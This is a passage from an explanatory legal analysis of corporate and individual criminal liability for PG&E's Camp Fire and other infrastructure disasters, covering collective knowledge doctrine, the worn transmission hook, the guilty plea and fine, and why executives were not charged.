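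Nyquist and colleagues are probably right. They cite the final instruction, which the court issued near the end of the trial, while Solow's description closely matches the ruling of December 2015. That ruling concerned only what prosecutors had told the grand jury, and Henderson could dismiss the indictment only if an error had prejudiced PG&E. The two accounts are also partly compatible, because a judge can let jurors combine what different employees knew and still require that at least one employee acted willfully.

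If so, the jury found that somebody at PG&E had willfully broken the rules, and the case is a weak precedent for convicting a company whose employees were all innocent. After the verdict, U.S. Attorney Brian Stretch said that it reflected "the choices and priorities set at the top", although his office had charged nobody at that level.

Critics of collective knowledge fear that it would turn ordinary mistakes into serious crimes. Weinstein and Ball, two lawyers quoted in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, objected that *Bank of New England* lets prosecutors convict companies for acts committed negligently or recklessly. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an article on the University of Chicago Law Review's website, gives the example of a tax preparation firm whose employee unknowingly submits a false return. Under the broadest version of the theory, the firm could be guilty because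 a colleague knew the truth but was out sick that day.

Solow argues that prosecutors don't need the theory because the law on willful blindness already covers an employee who splits up information to keep the company ignorant. But that doctrine requires someone to have done so deliberately, and a large company can also lose track of information it holds through poor filing, reorganisations and staff turnover. The example of the sick employee is a good reason not to convict a firm over one day's lapse, but a much weaker defence for a company that had a warning in its files for 31 years, as PG&E did before the Camp Fire.

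### The hook on tower 27/222

Most of the public evidence about the Camp Fire comes from the Butte County District Attorney's *The Camp Fire Public Report* (2020), which the consumer group TURN attached to a filing opposing PG&E's certification as a safe utility. The report summarises a special grand jury investigation that heard nearly 100 witnesses over about a year. Prosecutors wanted a grand jury partly because it could compel reluctant witnesses to testify. They accused PG&E of providing current and former employees with lawyers who encouraged them to stay silent.

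The Great Western Power Company built the line between about 1919 and 1921, and PG&E bought it in 1930. At tower 27/222, the live cable hung from a string of insulators, which hung from an iron hook. The hook passed through a hole in a metal plate on the tower's arm. Whenever the wind swung the insulators, the hook rubbed against the plate, and both slowly wore away. The hook was about 97 years old when it broke. PG&E had no record of who made it or what metal it was made of, although the metal's hardness affects how quickly it wears.

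PG&E had known about this kind of wear since at least 1987, when a crew found grooves in the hooks and plates on another part of the same original line and a supervisor sent the parts to the company's laboratory. The laboratory's report included photographs of the grooves, recorded a concern that the parts might not hold the weight hanging from them, and listed wind as a possible cause. The laboratory tested the strength of the parts but did not analyse the metal.

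In 2009 PG&E hired a consultancy, Quanta Technologies, to review its transmission system. Quanta reported in 2010 that 44% of PG&E's 115,000-volt structures dated from before 1931. It estimated the service life of the relevant tower attachments at 80 years in mild conditions, 57 in average conditions and 35 in severe wind. Quanta recommended that workers climb the structures to inspect them every three to five years, and that PG&E start by sampling those more than 80 years old.

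PG&E did not adopt these recommendations. A senior director later told investigators that the study relied on equipment failures from a single two-year period and contained statistical errors. These may have been fair criticisms of Quanta's failure rates, but they didn't affect the more basic finding that very old equipment needs closer inspection. PG&E also kept citing Quanta's figures on the age of its equipment for the next seven years.

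The last warning came in 2018. In March, a crew found worn plates on a line in the East Bay and sent them to the laboratory, which this time estimated how fast they were wearing. Its June 20 report estimated wear of 0.007 inches a year, or about two-thirds of an inch over 97 years, and a useful life of 97 to 100 years. PG&E still had hooks and plates of about that age in service, but it did not circulate the report internally or order targeted inspections of them. The hook on tower 27/222 broke less than five months after the report.

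PG&E had meanwhile made its inspections less frequent and less thorough, and had given the work to less qualified people. For about ten years, the maintenance engineer for the rural northern region had no engineering education or training. The employees who inspected the line told investigators that nobody could judge the hooks from the ground, or from a helicopter flying at 30 to 40 miles per hour. The district attorney's investigators rejected the claim about helicopters. Even if true, the explanation would not have helped PG&E much, because it would mean the company relied on inspections that could not detect the problem. After the fire, closer inspections found worn hooks and plates throughout PG&E's transmission system.

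According to the report, PG&E also manipulated the scores it used to choose projects. In 2014, an unnecessary project scored higher for safety than replacing some temporary poles that were not expected to survive the winter. Prosecutors said the unnecessary project's sole purpose was to move spending from the expense budget to the capital budget, where it could earn shareholders a return.

### Matching the evidence to the crimes

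To convict PG&E of involuntary manslaughter, prosecutors had to prove four things about each death:

- PG&E owed the victim a legal duty.
- It failed to perform that duty.
- The failure was criminally negligent.
- The failure caused the death.

PG&E's duty was clear because, since January 2017, a state law had required electric companies to maintain their lines in a way that minimises the risk of catastrophic wildfire. A CPUC rule also requires lines to be "inspected frequently and thoroughly", but PG&E's inspectors were not checking the hooks. Causation was clear for 84 of the 85 deaths. Mike Ramsey, the district attorney, left out the other death because the person might have died by suicide as the fire approached, according to KQED's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to Involuntary Manslaughter in Deadly Camp Fire* (2020).

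Criminal negligence required that PG&E acted recklessly in a way that created a high risk of death or serious injury, and that a reasonable person would have known of that risk. The evidence was that PG&E used a 97-year-old hook of unknown metal to hold up a live 115,000-volt cable in a dry canyon known for high winds, and nobody checked the hook for wear. The towers on this line were designed for winds of about 56 miles per hour, but PG&E's instruments had recorded gusts of more than 70 miles per hour in the canyon.

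The charge of unlawfully causing a fire required recklessness. Prosecutors had to show that PG&E was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of fire and ignored it, and that doing so was a gross departure from what a reasonable person would have done. They had ample evidence that the company knew equipment failures cause fires. In a 2006 internal analysis, PG&E counted 20 such fires in the previous year. In 2015 and 2016, it caused an average of 243 fires a year, about a third of them through equipment failure. In 2008, a connector had failed on the same line as the hook, which let a live cable touch the steel tower and sent molten metal onto the dry vegetation below. In 2013, PG&E had also identified the canyon as a high fire danger area.

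The recklessness charge raised the same problem as the San Bruno case. The people who did the 2006 analysis may have known nothing about hooks, and the scientist who calculated the wear rate in 2018 may have known nothing about the canyon. Prosecutors wrote that it would be almost impossible to prove that someone making decisions in 1995 knew they were creating the risk of a catastrophic fire more than 20 years later, but that the corporation "is tasked with that knowledge". This is a collective knowledge argument, though their report does not use the term.

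The manslaughter charges depended less on that argument. A jury deciding whether PG&E was criminally negligent can ask what a careful utility would have done with a 97-year-old hook, without working out which employee knew what.

No jury tested either theory, because PG&E pleaded guilty. At a trial, its lawyers could have pointed out that the 2018 estimate concerned plates from a different line and that no inspector had recorded any wear on tower 27/222. The prosecutors also overstated some of their case, writing that PG&E "fully intended" to run the cable until it failed when they had inferred this largely from the lack of any plan to replace it by 2022. The hook failed, not the cable, and the case about the hook is much more convincing because PG&E's own staff had documented how such hooks wear out.

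### The decision to leave the power on

Investigators first looked closely at a more obvious decision, PG&E's choice to leave the power on on November 8, 2018. Two days earlier, the company had warned about 70,000 customers in nine counties of a possible shutoff that day because of dangerous fire weather. The wind in the canyon before the hook broke exceeded the shutoff threshold in the guide on PG&E's website.

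But PG&E would not have turned off this line even if it had gone ahead with the shutoff, because the full policy it had filed with the CPUC exempted all transmission lines of 115,000 volts and above. The public guide left this out, apparently to keep the explanation simple, and prosecutors called the result misleading. The committee that wrote the policy had considered including all 115,000-volt lines, or only those in places such as high-fire-threat areas. It chose to include only lines of 70,000 volts and below, and PG&E produced no document explaining why.

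The district attorney found no evidence that this exemption was reckless or criminally negligent. That seems right, even though shutting off this line would have prevented the Camp Fire. The policy was only two months old, and the committee had at least weighed the alternatives. Shutting off a transmission line can also black out far more people than shutting off a local one, which creates its own dangers. PG&E had no comparable reason for leaving the hooks unchecked.

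### Why the fine was $3.5 million

In June 2020, PG&E pleaded guilty to every charge. Prosecutors had not reduced any of them in return. The company also admitted that the fire had seriously injured a firefighter and other survivors and burned about 18,800 buildings. PG&E was still on probation for the San Bruno crimes, and the first special condition in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2017) barred it from committing another crime.

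PG&E had a strong reason to settle the case quickly. It was trying to leave bankruptcy by June 30, and a long homicide trial would have left its future uncertain. So its guilty plea doesn't prove that prosecutors would have won on every count. Still, the public record of the hook is detailed enough that a manslaughter conviction would not have been surprising.

PG&E received the maximum fine, but reports of the amount differ. According to the district attorney, the limit was $10,000 for each of the 84 manslaughter counts and $50,000 for the one count of unlawfully causing a fire, which comes to $890,000. KQED reported a maximum fine of $3.48 million.

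The $890,000 is probably only the base fine. California adds state and county assessments and a surcharge to criminal fines, which can roughly quadruple the amount a defendant pays. That fits the reported total, which is 3.9 times the base. If so, PG&E paid about $39,000 for each death.

The agreement also required PG&E to pay $500,000 towards the cost of the investigation and related expenses. PG&E promised up to $15 million over five years to supply water to residents affected when the fire destroyed a canal. Patti Savage, who lost a home in the fire, told KQED the punishment was "a slap on the hand".

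### Why the later charges did not end in convictions

Prosecutors charged PG&E again after the Kincade Fire of 2019 and the Zogg Fire of 2020, but both cases ended in settlements without a conviction.

Nobody died in the Kincade Fire, so manslaughter was not a possible charge. The Zogg Fire is harder to distinguish from the Camp Fire. It killed four people, and the evidence of what PG&E knew was stronger in one respect, because the company had marked for removal the tree that later fell on the line. Before the Camp Fire, PG&E knew that hooks like the one that failed wore out, but there is no record that anyone had noticed the wear on that hook.

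The difference in outcome may have had more to do with money than with guilt, as it did in Sonoma County's decision to settle the Kincade case. The $50 million Zogg settlement was about 14 times the Camp Fire fine, although it covered four deaths instead of 84.

### Manslaughter by bad management

Since 2008, Britain has had a homicide offence designed for companies. Before then, prosecutors generally had to prove that a senior person who counted as the company's "directing mind" was personally guilty of manslaughter. This made large companies much harder to convict than small ones, whose owners often supervised the work themselves.

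The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed that requirement. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. Senior management's role must be a substantial element in the breach. Jurors may consider whether attitudes, policies or accepted practices within the organisation encouraged the failure. The fine has no upper limit, and a court can order the organisation to publicise its conviction. Individuals cannot be guilty of the new offence, but prosecutors can still charge them with ordinary manslaughter.

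This law would have suited the Camp Fire case better than collective knowledge does. Prosecutors could have argued directly that PG&E managed its inspections so badly that nobody checked the hooks, without having to combine a 1987 laboratory report with a 2006 risk analysis to establish the company's state of mind. They would still have had to tie the failure to senior managers, but the cuts to inspections and the rejection of Quanta's advice would have been good initial evidence.

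### The Justice Department's change of policy

The U.S. Justice Department has moved toward tying corporate prosecutions to wrongdoing by individuals. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of its criminal division, said that enforcement of the foreign bribery law should focus on individual misconduct instead of "collective knowledge theories". According to Nyquist and colleagues, Galeotti and Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche went further that December, saying that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual whose conduct can fairly be attributed to it. Galeotti allowed for exceptions.

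*Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation*, a critique in the William & Mary Law Review, uses PG&E's 2020 plea as an example in contending that corporate convictions benefit the people who did wrong, because shareholders, employees and customers pay in their place. But Ramsey's office had looked for an individual to charge over the Camp Fire and found insufficient evidence, so dropping the case against PG&E would not have made any manager easier to convict.

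Under the new policy, federal prosecutors would probably not have brought a case like the Camp Fire one. The San Bruno case is less clear. If the jury had to find that a particular employee acted willfully, prosecutors may have had enough evidence to charge that employee, and the policy would then have let them charge the company too.

Nyquist and colleagues, who work at a law firm that defends companies, advise clients not to relax, because a later administration could reverse the policy and still have time to bring charges over conduct from this period. Prosecutors may also treat a company's internal barriers to sharing information as deliberate. The policy does not bind state prosecutors, who brought all the criminal charges over the Camp, Kincade and Zogg fires.

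## Why was no one at PG&E prosecuted?

Butte County's prosecutors repeatedly discussed charging individuals at PG&E, including executives, over the Camp Fire deaths, but decided they had too little evidence against any one person. California law required proof of what an officer personally knew, nobody had recorded the wear on the hook, and many of the decisions that led to the fire were decades old. In 2022, the lead prosecutor said they had also run out of time.

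### An officer has to know

The main precedent is *Sea Horse Ranch, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1994), a California Court of Appeal case. One evening in March 1992, at least eight horses escaped from a ranch in Half Moon Bay onto an unlit stretch of Highway 1. A car hit one of them, and the impact killed a 76-year-old passenger. The ranch's fence posts were rotten, and a board fell off when a police officer leaned on it. Prosecutors charged both the ranch, which was a corporation, and its president, Al Shipley, with involuntary manslaughter.

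Shipley replied that he had not known about the fence and that prosecutors were blaming him for his job title. The court agreed that a title is not enough and said an officer is guilty of negligent homicide only if he or she was "personally aware of the omissions or other behavior" that amounted to criminal negligence. But it let the charge go ahead because of evidence that Shipley did know. Groups of horses had run loose on the highway near the ranch four times in 1991 and early 1992, and the humane society had cited him for one of those incidents. At that stage prosecutors needed only reasonable grounds for suspicion, so the ruling did not decide whether Shipley was guilty.

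An officer who takes no part in a crime is guilty only if he both knew about it and had control over it. The court cited a 1951 case about a company that polluted the air by burning old car bodies. The officer who ran the burning was guilty, but the company secretary, who knew about it and had no power to stop it, was not. The judges also distinguished Shipley from the president of a multinational corporation whose employees are negligent thousands of miles away, which makes Shipley's case harder to use against the head of a large utility.

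The prosecutors applied this rule correctly but misdescribed respondeat superior, writing that it makes top executives liable for their subordinates and does not apply in criminal cases. It makes the employer liable, and California courts do hold companies guilty of crimes because of what their employees did. In *Granite Construction Co. v. Superior Court* (1983), a company argued that crimes against people, unlike crimes against property, have little to do with profit. The California Court of Appeal answered that management may "shortcut expensive safety precautions" to save money. The prosecutors' mistake did not affect their decision about individuals, because an executive's guilt still depended on the test in *Sea Horse Ranch*.

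### Nobody recorded the wear

Prosecutors believed that the wear on the hook had been visible for at least 50 years and that scores of employees should have been in a position to see it. They concluded that because apparently nobody had noticed it, they could not prove that any single person was negligent. Taken literally, this reasoning is wrong, because failing to notice a danger can itself be negligent. A lifeguard who never looks at the pool cannot defend himself by saying that he did not see anyone drowning. A better reason for not charging the inspectors is that they were doing what PG&E had told them to do.

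Their grand jury testimony, which ABC10 obtained in 2022, supports this. Several inspectors said they had not known to look for worn hooks, and one had never heard of a hook failing. PG&E once scheduled three inspections of the line a year but began making cuts in the 1990s. By 2018 it scheduled one inspection every five years and one flight along the line in each of the other four years. One of its flight plans covered almost 1,700 towers in six hours, which left less than 13 seconds for each tower. Supervisors received monthly reports that showed their inspection costs in red or green, and PG&E used these reports to set bonuses.

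Prosecutors wanted the inspectors' evidence against the company and its leaders, and did not want to charge the inspectors themselves. When one of the first inspectors to testify invoked his right not to incriminate himself, the judge granted him use immunity, so he had to answer but prosecutors could not use his answers against him. Almost every PG&E worker who testified asked for the same protection. Use immunity still allows a prosecution based on other evidence, but makes it harder. To some extent, prosecutors gave up possible cases against the witnesses to build the case against PG&E.

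It was also unclear who was responsible for the hooks. One PG&E division maintained the steel towers and another maintained the power lines. The hooks connected the two, and each division assumed that the other was maintaining them. Committees made many of the larger decisions. One committee was supposed to have met in 2010 to review the advice from Quanta, the consultancy that recommended climbing inspections. Two committee members who were listed as required attendees could not remember the meeting.

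Giving each part a named owner would have solved some of this problem. If PG&E had made one engineer responsible for hooks, its laboratory would have had an obvious person to send its June 2018 report on wear to, and that engineer would have had more than four months to order inspections before the fire. Ignoring the report might then have been criminally negligent. But the engineer would also have needed the money and authority to act, because *Sea Horse Ranch* requires control as well as knowledge. An engineer without a budget would mainly have been someone convenient to blame. The greatest benefit would probably have come before any prosecution, since the engineer would have had a reason to check the hooks.

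### What did the executives know?

The most direct testimony about senior managers came from David Gabbard, the senior director who planned replacements for PG&E's transmission lines. He told the grand jury that he knew of "prominent" wildfire risks from "deteriorated and dilapidated infrastructure". He said he had told his supervisor, Kevin Dasso; Dasso's supervisor, Patrick Hogan; and the chief executive, Geisha Williams.

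This evidence is much less specific than the evidence against Shipley, who knew that horses were getting out of his ranch. Gabbard described a general problem with old equipment, and he testified that he did not know 100-year-old parts were still hanging in the towers. If so, he could not have warned the executives about them. Prosecutors would have had to prove that an executive knew, in time to do something about it, that nobody was checking such parts, or at least that the inspections of old lines were badly inadequate.

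The prosecutors argued that they could not show that anyone making decisions in 1995 had foreseen such a fire. This argument is weaker, because manslaughter does not require proof of actual foresight. California law presumes that a defendant was aware of a risk if a reasonable person would have been. A manager who knew that inspections were inadequate could not escape liability just by failing to think about the consequences.

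The age of the decisions was still an obstacle. A manager who cut inspections in 1995 could point out that the hook was less worn then and that later managers had two decades to reverse the cuts. Managers could not have used this defence for the 2018 laboratory report, but the supervisor who had ordered that study testified that he knew of no action by PG&E's leaders in response. Prosecutors regarded him as one of the people trying to do the right thing.

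Marc Noel, the lead prosecutor, told ABC10 that "we ran out of time", a reason missing from the official explanation. California limits a grand jury investigation of this kind to one year. Prosecutors can file charges without a grand jury, as they did in *Sea Horse Ranch*, but Noel's team would have lost a valuable way to make reluctant employees testify. According to ABC10, the team was not sure that more time would have produced enough evidence to convict an executive. On the evidence now public, their decision not to charge any executive with manslaughter looks reasonable.

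### Could an executive be guilty without knowing?

Under the American responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive who had the power to prevent a violation of certain public-welfare laws can be guilty of it even if prosecutors don't show that the executive knew about it. The doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president over shipments of mislabelled and adulterated drugs, even though he had no personal connection with the shipments.

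The court developed the rule in *United States v. Park* (1975), after inspectors found evidence of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse owned by Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Acme's president, Park, said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates", but officials had written to him about similar conditions in Philadelphia. The court upheld his conviction. Prosecutors had to show that he had the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. An officer can answer that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation, but Park could not show this. He was fined $50 on each of five counts.

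California courts use the doctrine too. In *People v. Matthews* (1992), the president of a circuit-board manufacturer wanted his arrest records sealed after prosecutors dropped the charges against him as part of a plea deal. He said he was four levels of management away from the people handling hazardous waste at one of the company's factories. The California Court of Appeal refused because some of the charges required no proof of negligence, and he had not shown that he lacked the power to prevent those violations.

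The doctrine can also be expensive for an officer in a civil case. The California Court of Appeal's *The People v. John F. Roscoe et al* (2008) concerned an underground tank that had leaked more than 3,000 gallons of petrol. John Roscoe, an officer of the family company that owned the tank, opened the county's notices about the delayed clean-up, thought they were form letters and passed them to an employee. The court upheld joint penalties of about $2.5 million against Roscoe, another officer and the company, which is about 70% of PG&E's criminal fine for the Camp Fire.

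PG&E's senior executives would have had trouble defending themselves under this standard. They had authority over the company's inspections, so they could not easily have claimed that they were powerless to have the hooks checked.

But the doctrine does not extend to manslaughter, which requires criminal intent or criminal negligence even if the defendant has broken a strict-liability law and somebody has died as a result. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *People v. Stuart* (1956). A pharmacist filled a prescription for an eight-day-old baby from a bottle labelled sodium citrate. The bottle also contained sodium nitrite, which looks much the same, and the baby died. The pharmacist had broken a law against preparing and selling adulterated drugs, which applied even to someone who had taken all reasonable care. The court still reversed his manslaughter conviction because he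 did not know about the nitrite and could not reasonably have known.

A legislature could create a strict-liability offence for utility officers whose companies neglect their lines, but it would probably carry a light penalty. Frulla, Solotorovsky and Luzadder (2013) explain in *Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* that these offences have historically brought little more than misdemeanour-level punishment. Low penalties make it easier to accept a conviction without proof of fault. A fine like Park's would have meant little to the families of the people who died in Paradise, but a long prison sentence for an executive who knew nothing about the hooks would be hard to justify.

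### The case for and against charging individuals

One objection to charging individuals is that a danger looks more obvious after it has killed someone. Noel showed an inspector a photograph of a badly worn hook and told him that an untrained law enforcement officer had taken it from a helicopter. The inspector replied that the officer "knew he wanted to take a picture of that". This was a fair reply, because each tower has hundreds of parts and the investigators knew which one had failed. But PG&E had known for decades that hooks could wear, and it could have told its inspectors to photograph them. The objection is therefore a better defense for the inspectors than for whoever decided what they should look for.

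Prosecutors might also charge the wrong people. The worker who last looked at a broken part is easy to identify, but often had little say over inspection schedules or replacements. Steve Bradley, whose 96-year-old grandmother died in the Camp Fire, told ABC10 that he did not blame an inspector who had no training.

The argument for prosecuting managers, on the other hand, is that shareholders and perhaps customers pay a company's fine, while a manager can collect bonuses for cheap inspections and leave years before anything breaks. The risk of prison would give that manager a personal reason to worry about the long term.

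Victims' families also want someone to answer for the deaths. Bill Johnson, the chief executive who pleaded guilty on PG&E's behalf, had joined the company about six months after the fire, according to KQED. Phil Binstock, whose father died in the fire, wanted to know why the people in charge before Johnson were not in prison. These are good reasons to investigate individuals thoroughly and to make clear in advance who is responsible for what, but they do not make up for missing evidence that a particular person committed a crime.

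### Resignations and an insured settlement

Several senior people did lose their jobs. Hogan, Dasso and another executive left in January 2019, and Williams stepped down later that month (Los Angeles Times, *PG&E Chief Executive Geisha Williams leaves as utility readies for possible bankruptcy*, 2019). Williams did not explain her departure, and the Camp Fire may not have been the only reason for it. The company was then facing bankruptcy, and regulators had just accused it of falsifying gas safety records.

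Williams received $2.5 million in cash severance. Equilar, an executive pay data firm, valued the whole package, including shares, at $4.1 million, more than PG&E's criminal fine. PG&E began restructuring its board the next month, and by 2022 almost all of its directors and top managers had changed, under pressure from Governor Gavin Newsom, the Sacramento Bee reported. One exception was John Simon, general counsel since 2017, who served as interim chief executive after Williams and was still PG&E's top lawyer in 2022.

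Former officers and directors also faced a civil suit. PG&E's bankruptcy plan created the Fire Victim Trust to compensate people harmed by the fires of 2015 to 2018, and gave it the company's right to sue its former leaders. The trust therefore sued over the damage they had allegedly done to PG&E, not over the victims' losses. It alleged that they had neglected their duty to ensure the utility's equipment would not kill people, according to the Associated Press (2022).

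The two sides settled for $117 million just before trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The PG&E Fire Victim Trust's *Fire Victim Trust Reports $117 Million Settlement of PG&E Directors & Officers* called it one of the largest settlements of its type in the United States. NBC Bay Area's *$117 Million Settlement Over PG&E Corporate Mismanagement in 2017, 2018 Wildfires* reported that the money came from a $200 million insurance policy PG&E carried for its former leaders, so they apparently did not have to pay it themselves.

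A court order required the trust to use the money for claims by federal agencies that had fought the fires and helped survivors, so it did not go to the families. Victims could still benefit indirectly, because paying off those claims would leave more of any later recoveries for them.

### The repair worker on the witness stand

After the Dixie Fire, a judge publicly questioned a PG&E repair worker about his own decisions. On July 13, 2021, the company had sent him to investigate a power outage in the Feather River Canyon. Through binoculars, he saw at least one blown fuse on a distant pole. A road crew repairing a bridge turned him back, and he drove several miles to find better radio reception. He reached the pole about four hours after first seeing it and found flames at the base of a tree leaning on the line.

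That September the worker testified for two hours before William Alsup, the federal judge who supervised PG&E's probation for the San Bruno crimes. Alsup asked why he had not driven a few minutes to a switch and cut the power before trying to reach the pole. According to Courthouse News' *PG&E ordered to explain why it didn't cut power before Dixie Fire*, the worker said he had seen no fire or fallen tree at that point. He added that PG&E's policy was not to cut customers' power without a reason, and that railway signals depended on the line.

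Alsup suspected a ground fault, in which current flows through a tree into the ground. The worker said PG&E had taught him about wildfire risks but given him no specific training on ground faults. He also withdrew his earlier remark to a dispatcher that a tree on the line had started the fire, explaining that he was not a fire investigator.

The answers from the worker who went to the scene pointed to decisions that other people had made about policy and training. Alsup pursued those people too, ordering PG&E to name the dispatchers and others who might have been involved in leaving the line on, and to say whether its sensors could detect a ground fault. But the worker had to defend himself in court earlier than the people who had trained him.

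### The fight over the grand jury transcript

The court concealed the repair worker's identity for his safety. PG&E wanted similar protection for every employee named in the Camp Fire grand jury transcript, more than 200 people including Williams. California normally makes such transcripts public within 10 days of an indictment. Prosecutors agreed to remove the names of local workers, who they said had done their jobs as instructed and might face reprisals from their neighbours, but opposed removing any others.

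Twenty-two current and former employees then sued to keep their names out as well, and PG&E paid for the suit. Their lawyer, Michael Shepard, argued that people throughout PG&E's territory were angry at its employees. The suit described the 22 as low- and mid-level employees, but ABC10's *Investigation* found that at least 16 had job titles with words such as "manager", "director" or "supervisor". It also reported that none of the suit's examples was a direct threat against a specific employee over the Camp Fire.

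The suit kept the whole transcript secret for about two years. The employees lost in a state appeals court, and in 2022 the California Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal. ABC10, which had argued for disclosure alongside the Wall Street Journal, then published 5,300 pages. Until then, the public had only the prosecutors' 92-page summary, with a handful of quotations from unnamed employees. That made it hard to judge whether prosecutors had been right to charge no one.

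The local workers' names remain hidden in the published transcript, which seems fair because they had little say over inspections. The hearing where the judge granted immunity is also still secret. Its record could show how prosecutors justified protecting witnesses they might otherwise have charged.

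## Have individuals been convicted after other infrastructure disasters?

Courts have convicted individuals after several other infrastructure disasters, but seldom of causing deaths. Of the six prosecutions compared here, only the Morandi Bridge case in Genoa led to homicide convictions, and those are open to appeal. The others ended in acquittals or in convictions for lesser offences, such as breaking mine-safety rules.

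| Disaster | Individuals charged | Evidence of what they knew | Result for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goseong fire, South Korea, 2019 | Seven current and former employees of the utility KEPCO | Alleged neglect of defects in poles and wires | All acquitted; final in 2023 |
| Pedrógão Grande fire, Portugal, 2017 | Two senior employees of the grid company and nine other people | Little; their lawyer said they had met their duties | All acquitted; prosecutors did not appeal for the grid employees |
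| Deepwater Horizon, Gulf of Mexico, 2010 | Two BP supervisors on the rig | Abnormal pressure readings hours before the explosion | Manslaughter charges failed; one pleaded guilty to a pollution offence, the other was acquitted |
| Upper Big Branch mine, West Virginia, 2010 | Chief executive Don Blankenship, after several subordinates | Daily reports of safety violations | One year in prison for a safety conspiracy; final |
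| Lac-Mégantic train, Quebec, 2013 | Driver, traffic controller and operations manager | The driver knew how many handbrakes he had set | All acquitted over the deaths; two later admitted safety offences |
| Morandi Bridge, Italy, 2018 | 57 people, from the chief executive to engineers and ministry officials | Decades of concern about corrosion | 32 convicted in July 2026; appeals to come |

### Two power-line fires without a conviction

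The Goseong fire began on April 4, 2019, when a Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) line broke and arced. It burned 1,260 hectares of forest and caused 89.9 billion won in property damage. Prosecutors charged seven current and former employees with professional negligence, which in South Korea means criminal carelessness in one's work.

The trial court found the evidence too weak. The appeals court added that even if the equipment was defective, judges should be cautious about punishing individual employees "rather than KEPCO itself", according to The Asia Business Daily's *‘Goseong·Sokcho Wildfire’ Burning Area Equivalent to 1,700 Soccer Fields*. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in October 2023.

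Butte County's prosecutors reasoned in a similar way about PG&E's employees, but they could charge the company with manslaughter. South Korea's general criminal code applies only to people, and a company can be convicted only under statutes that specifically allow it. If prosecutors there are cautious about blaming employees, there may be nobody they can convict.

In another case, Korean courts convicted a fairly senior KEPCO manager after a subcontractor's worker was electrocuted during work on a transmission tower that KEPCO had asked to have moved. Kim reports in *Subcontracted Worker Dies in 'Songjeontap Construction'* that the Supreme Court upheld a suspended 10-month prison sentence for the manager, who was head of KEPCO's regional headquarters, and a fine of 7 million won for the company. The manager was guilty of manslaughter and of breaking the Industrial Safety and Health Act. That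 Act sets out duties towards workers, which probably gave prosecutors a clearer breach to prove than they had at Goseong.

The Portuguese case was much deadlier. The Pedrógão Grande fires of June 2017 killed 65 people and injured more than 200, according to the Universidade de Coimbra's *O complexo de incêndios de Pedrógão Grande* (2017). Eleven people stood trial: the local fire commander, five local politicians and officials, three employees of a road company, and two employees of the grid company EDP Distribuição (now E-Redes). The grid employees, José Geria and Casimiro Pedro, each faced 63 counts of homicide.

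A court in Leiria acquitted all 11 defendants in 2022. It also rejected the civil claims and blamed mainly the extreme weather, Agroportal reported. The grid employees' lawyer said the judges had found that both men fulfilled their duties, and that they and the company had done more than the law required. He was speaking for his clients, but his account has some support from the prosecutors' decision to appeal seven of the acquittals but not those of the grid employees.

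The origin of the fire is a separate dispute. In Divergente's 2025 podcast *Linhas que Queimam*, the University of Coimbra fire scientist Domingos Xavier Viegas blamed branches touching power lines and accused EDP Distribuição of forging evidence. The forgery allegation is serious and needs independent proof. Even if Viegas is right about the branches, prosecutors would still have had to prove that Geria or Pedro was careless.

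### A rig, a mine and a train

The Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling a well for BP when it exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 workers. Hours before the explosion, the crew had lowered the pressure in the well to test whether it was sealed. Pressure in the drill pipe rose again, a sign that oil or gas was entering the well. BP's two supervisors on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, accepted a mistaken explanation for the reading, and work continued.

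In 2013, BP pleaded guilty over the Deepwater Horizon disaster to 11 counts of manslaughter under a federal law on deaths aboard ships, as well as to obstructing Congress and to two environmental offences. It agreed to pay $4 billion. BP admitted that its two supervisors on the rig had been negligent, but prosecutors failed to convict either man over the deaths.

The shipping law covers captains, engineers, pilots and other people employed on a vessel. In *United States v. Kaluza* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "other people" meant those responsible for running the ship, not for drilling the well. Prosecutors then dropped the ordinary manslaughter charges, which required gross negligence, because they no longer thought they could prove them. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour and got 10 months' probation. Kaluza contested the same charge, and a jury acquitted him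 in 2016. The two supervisors had more reason to test the law than the company, which had a business to protect by settling quickly.

Two weeks before the rig exploded, a blast at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners. Prosecutors worked their way up the company. The mine's superintendent, Gary May, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included warning miners when inspectors were coming and was sentenced to 21 months in prison. In December 2015, a jury convicted Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to willfully violate mine-safety standards.

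Prosecutors had unusually direct evidence of Blankenship's own conduct. He received daily reports of the mine's violations, pressed managers for more coal, and recorded many of his own phone calls, which prosecutors played to the jury. But they never charged him with the deaths, so they did not have to show that a violation he tolerated had set off the explosion. The jury acquitted him of the more serious charges, including misleading investors about safety. The judge gave him the maximum sentence for the misdemeanour, one year in prison and a $250,000 fine, and his appeals failed.

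The Lac-Mégantic prosecution started much lower in the company hierarchy. In July 2013 Thomas Harding parked a train of 72 oil tank cars for the night on a slope above the Quebec town. He set seven handbrakes, but Canadian investigators later estimated that the train needed at least 17. The locomotive's air brakes held the train until firefighters shut off the engine to put out a fire. The air then leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

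Prosecutors charged Harding, the traffic controller Richard Labrie and the operations manager Jean Demaître with criminal negligence causing death. The defence pointed to the railway's own practices, including its use of one-person crews. The jury acquitted all three in January 2018 after nine days of deliberation.

Soon afterwards, Harding and five managers, including Demaître and the railway's former president, admitted breaking federal rules on securing a parked train. The managers were fined C$50,000 each, and Harding received a six-month sentence to serve in the community. This charge was easier to prove than the manslaughter-type charge and was brought against more senior people, but the punishment was very light for 47 deaths.

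### The Morandi Bridge

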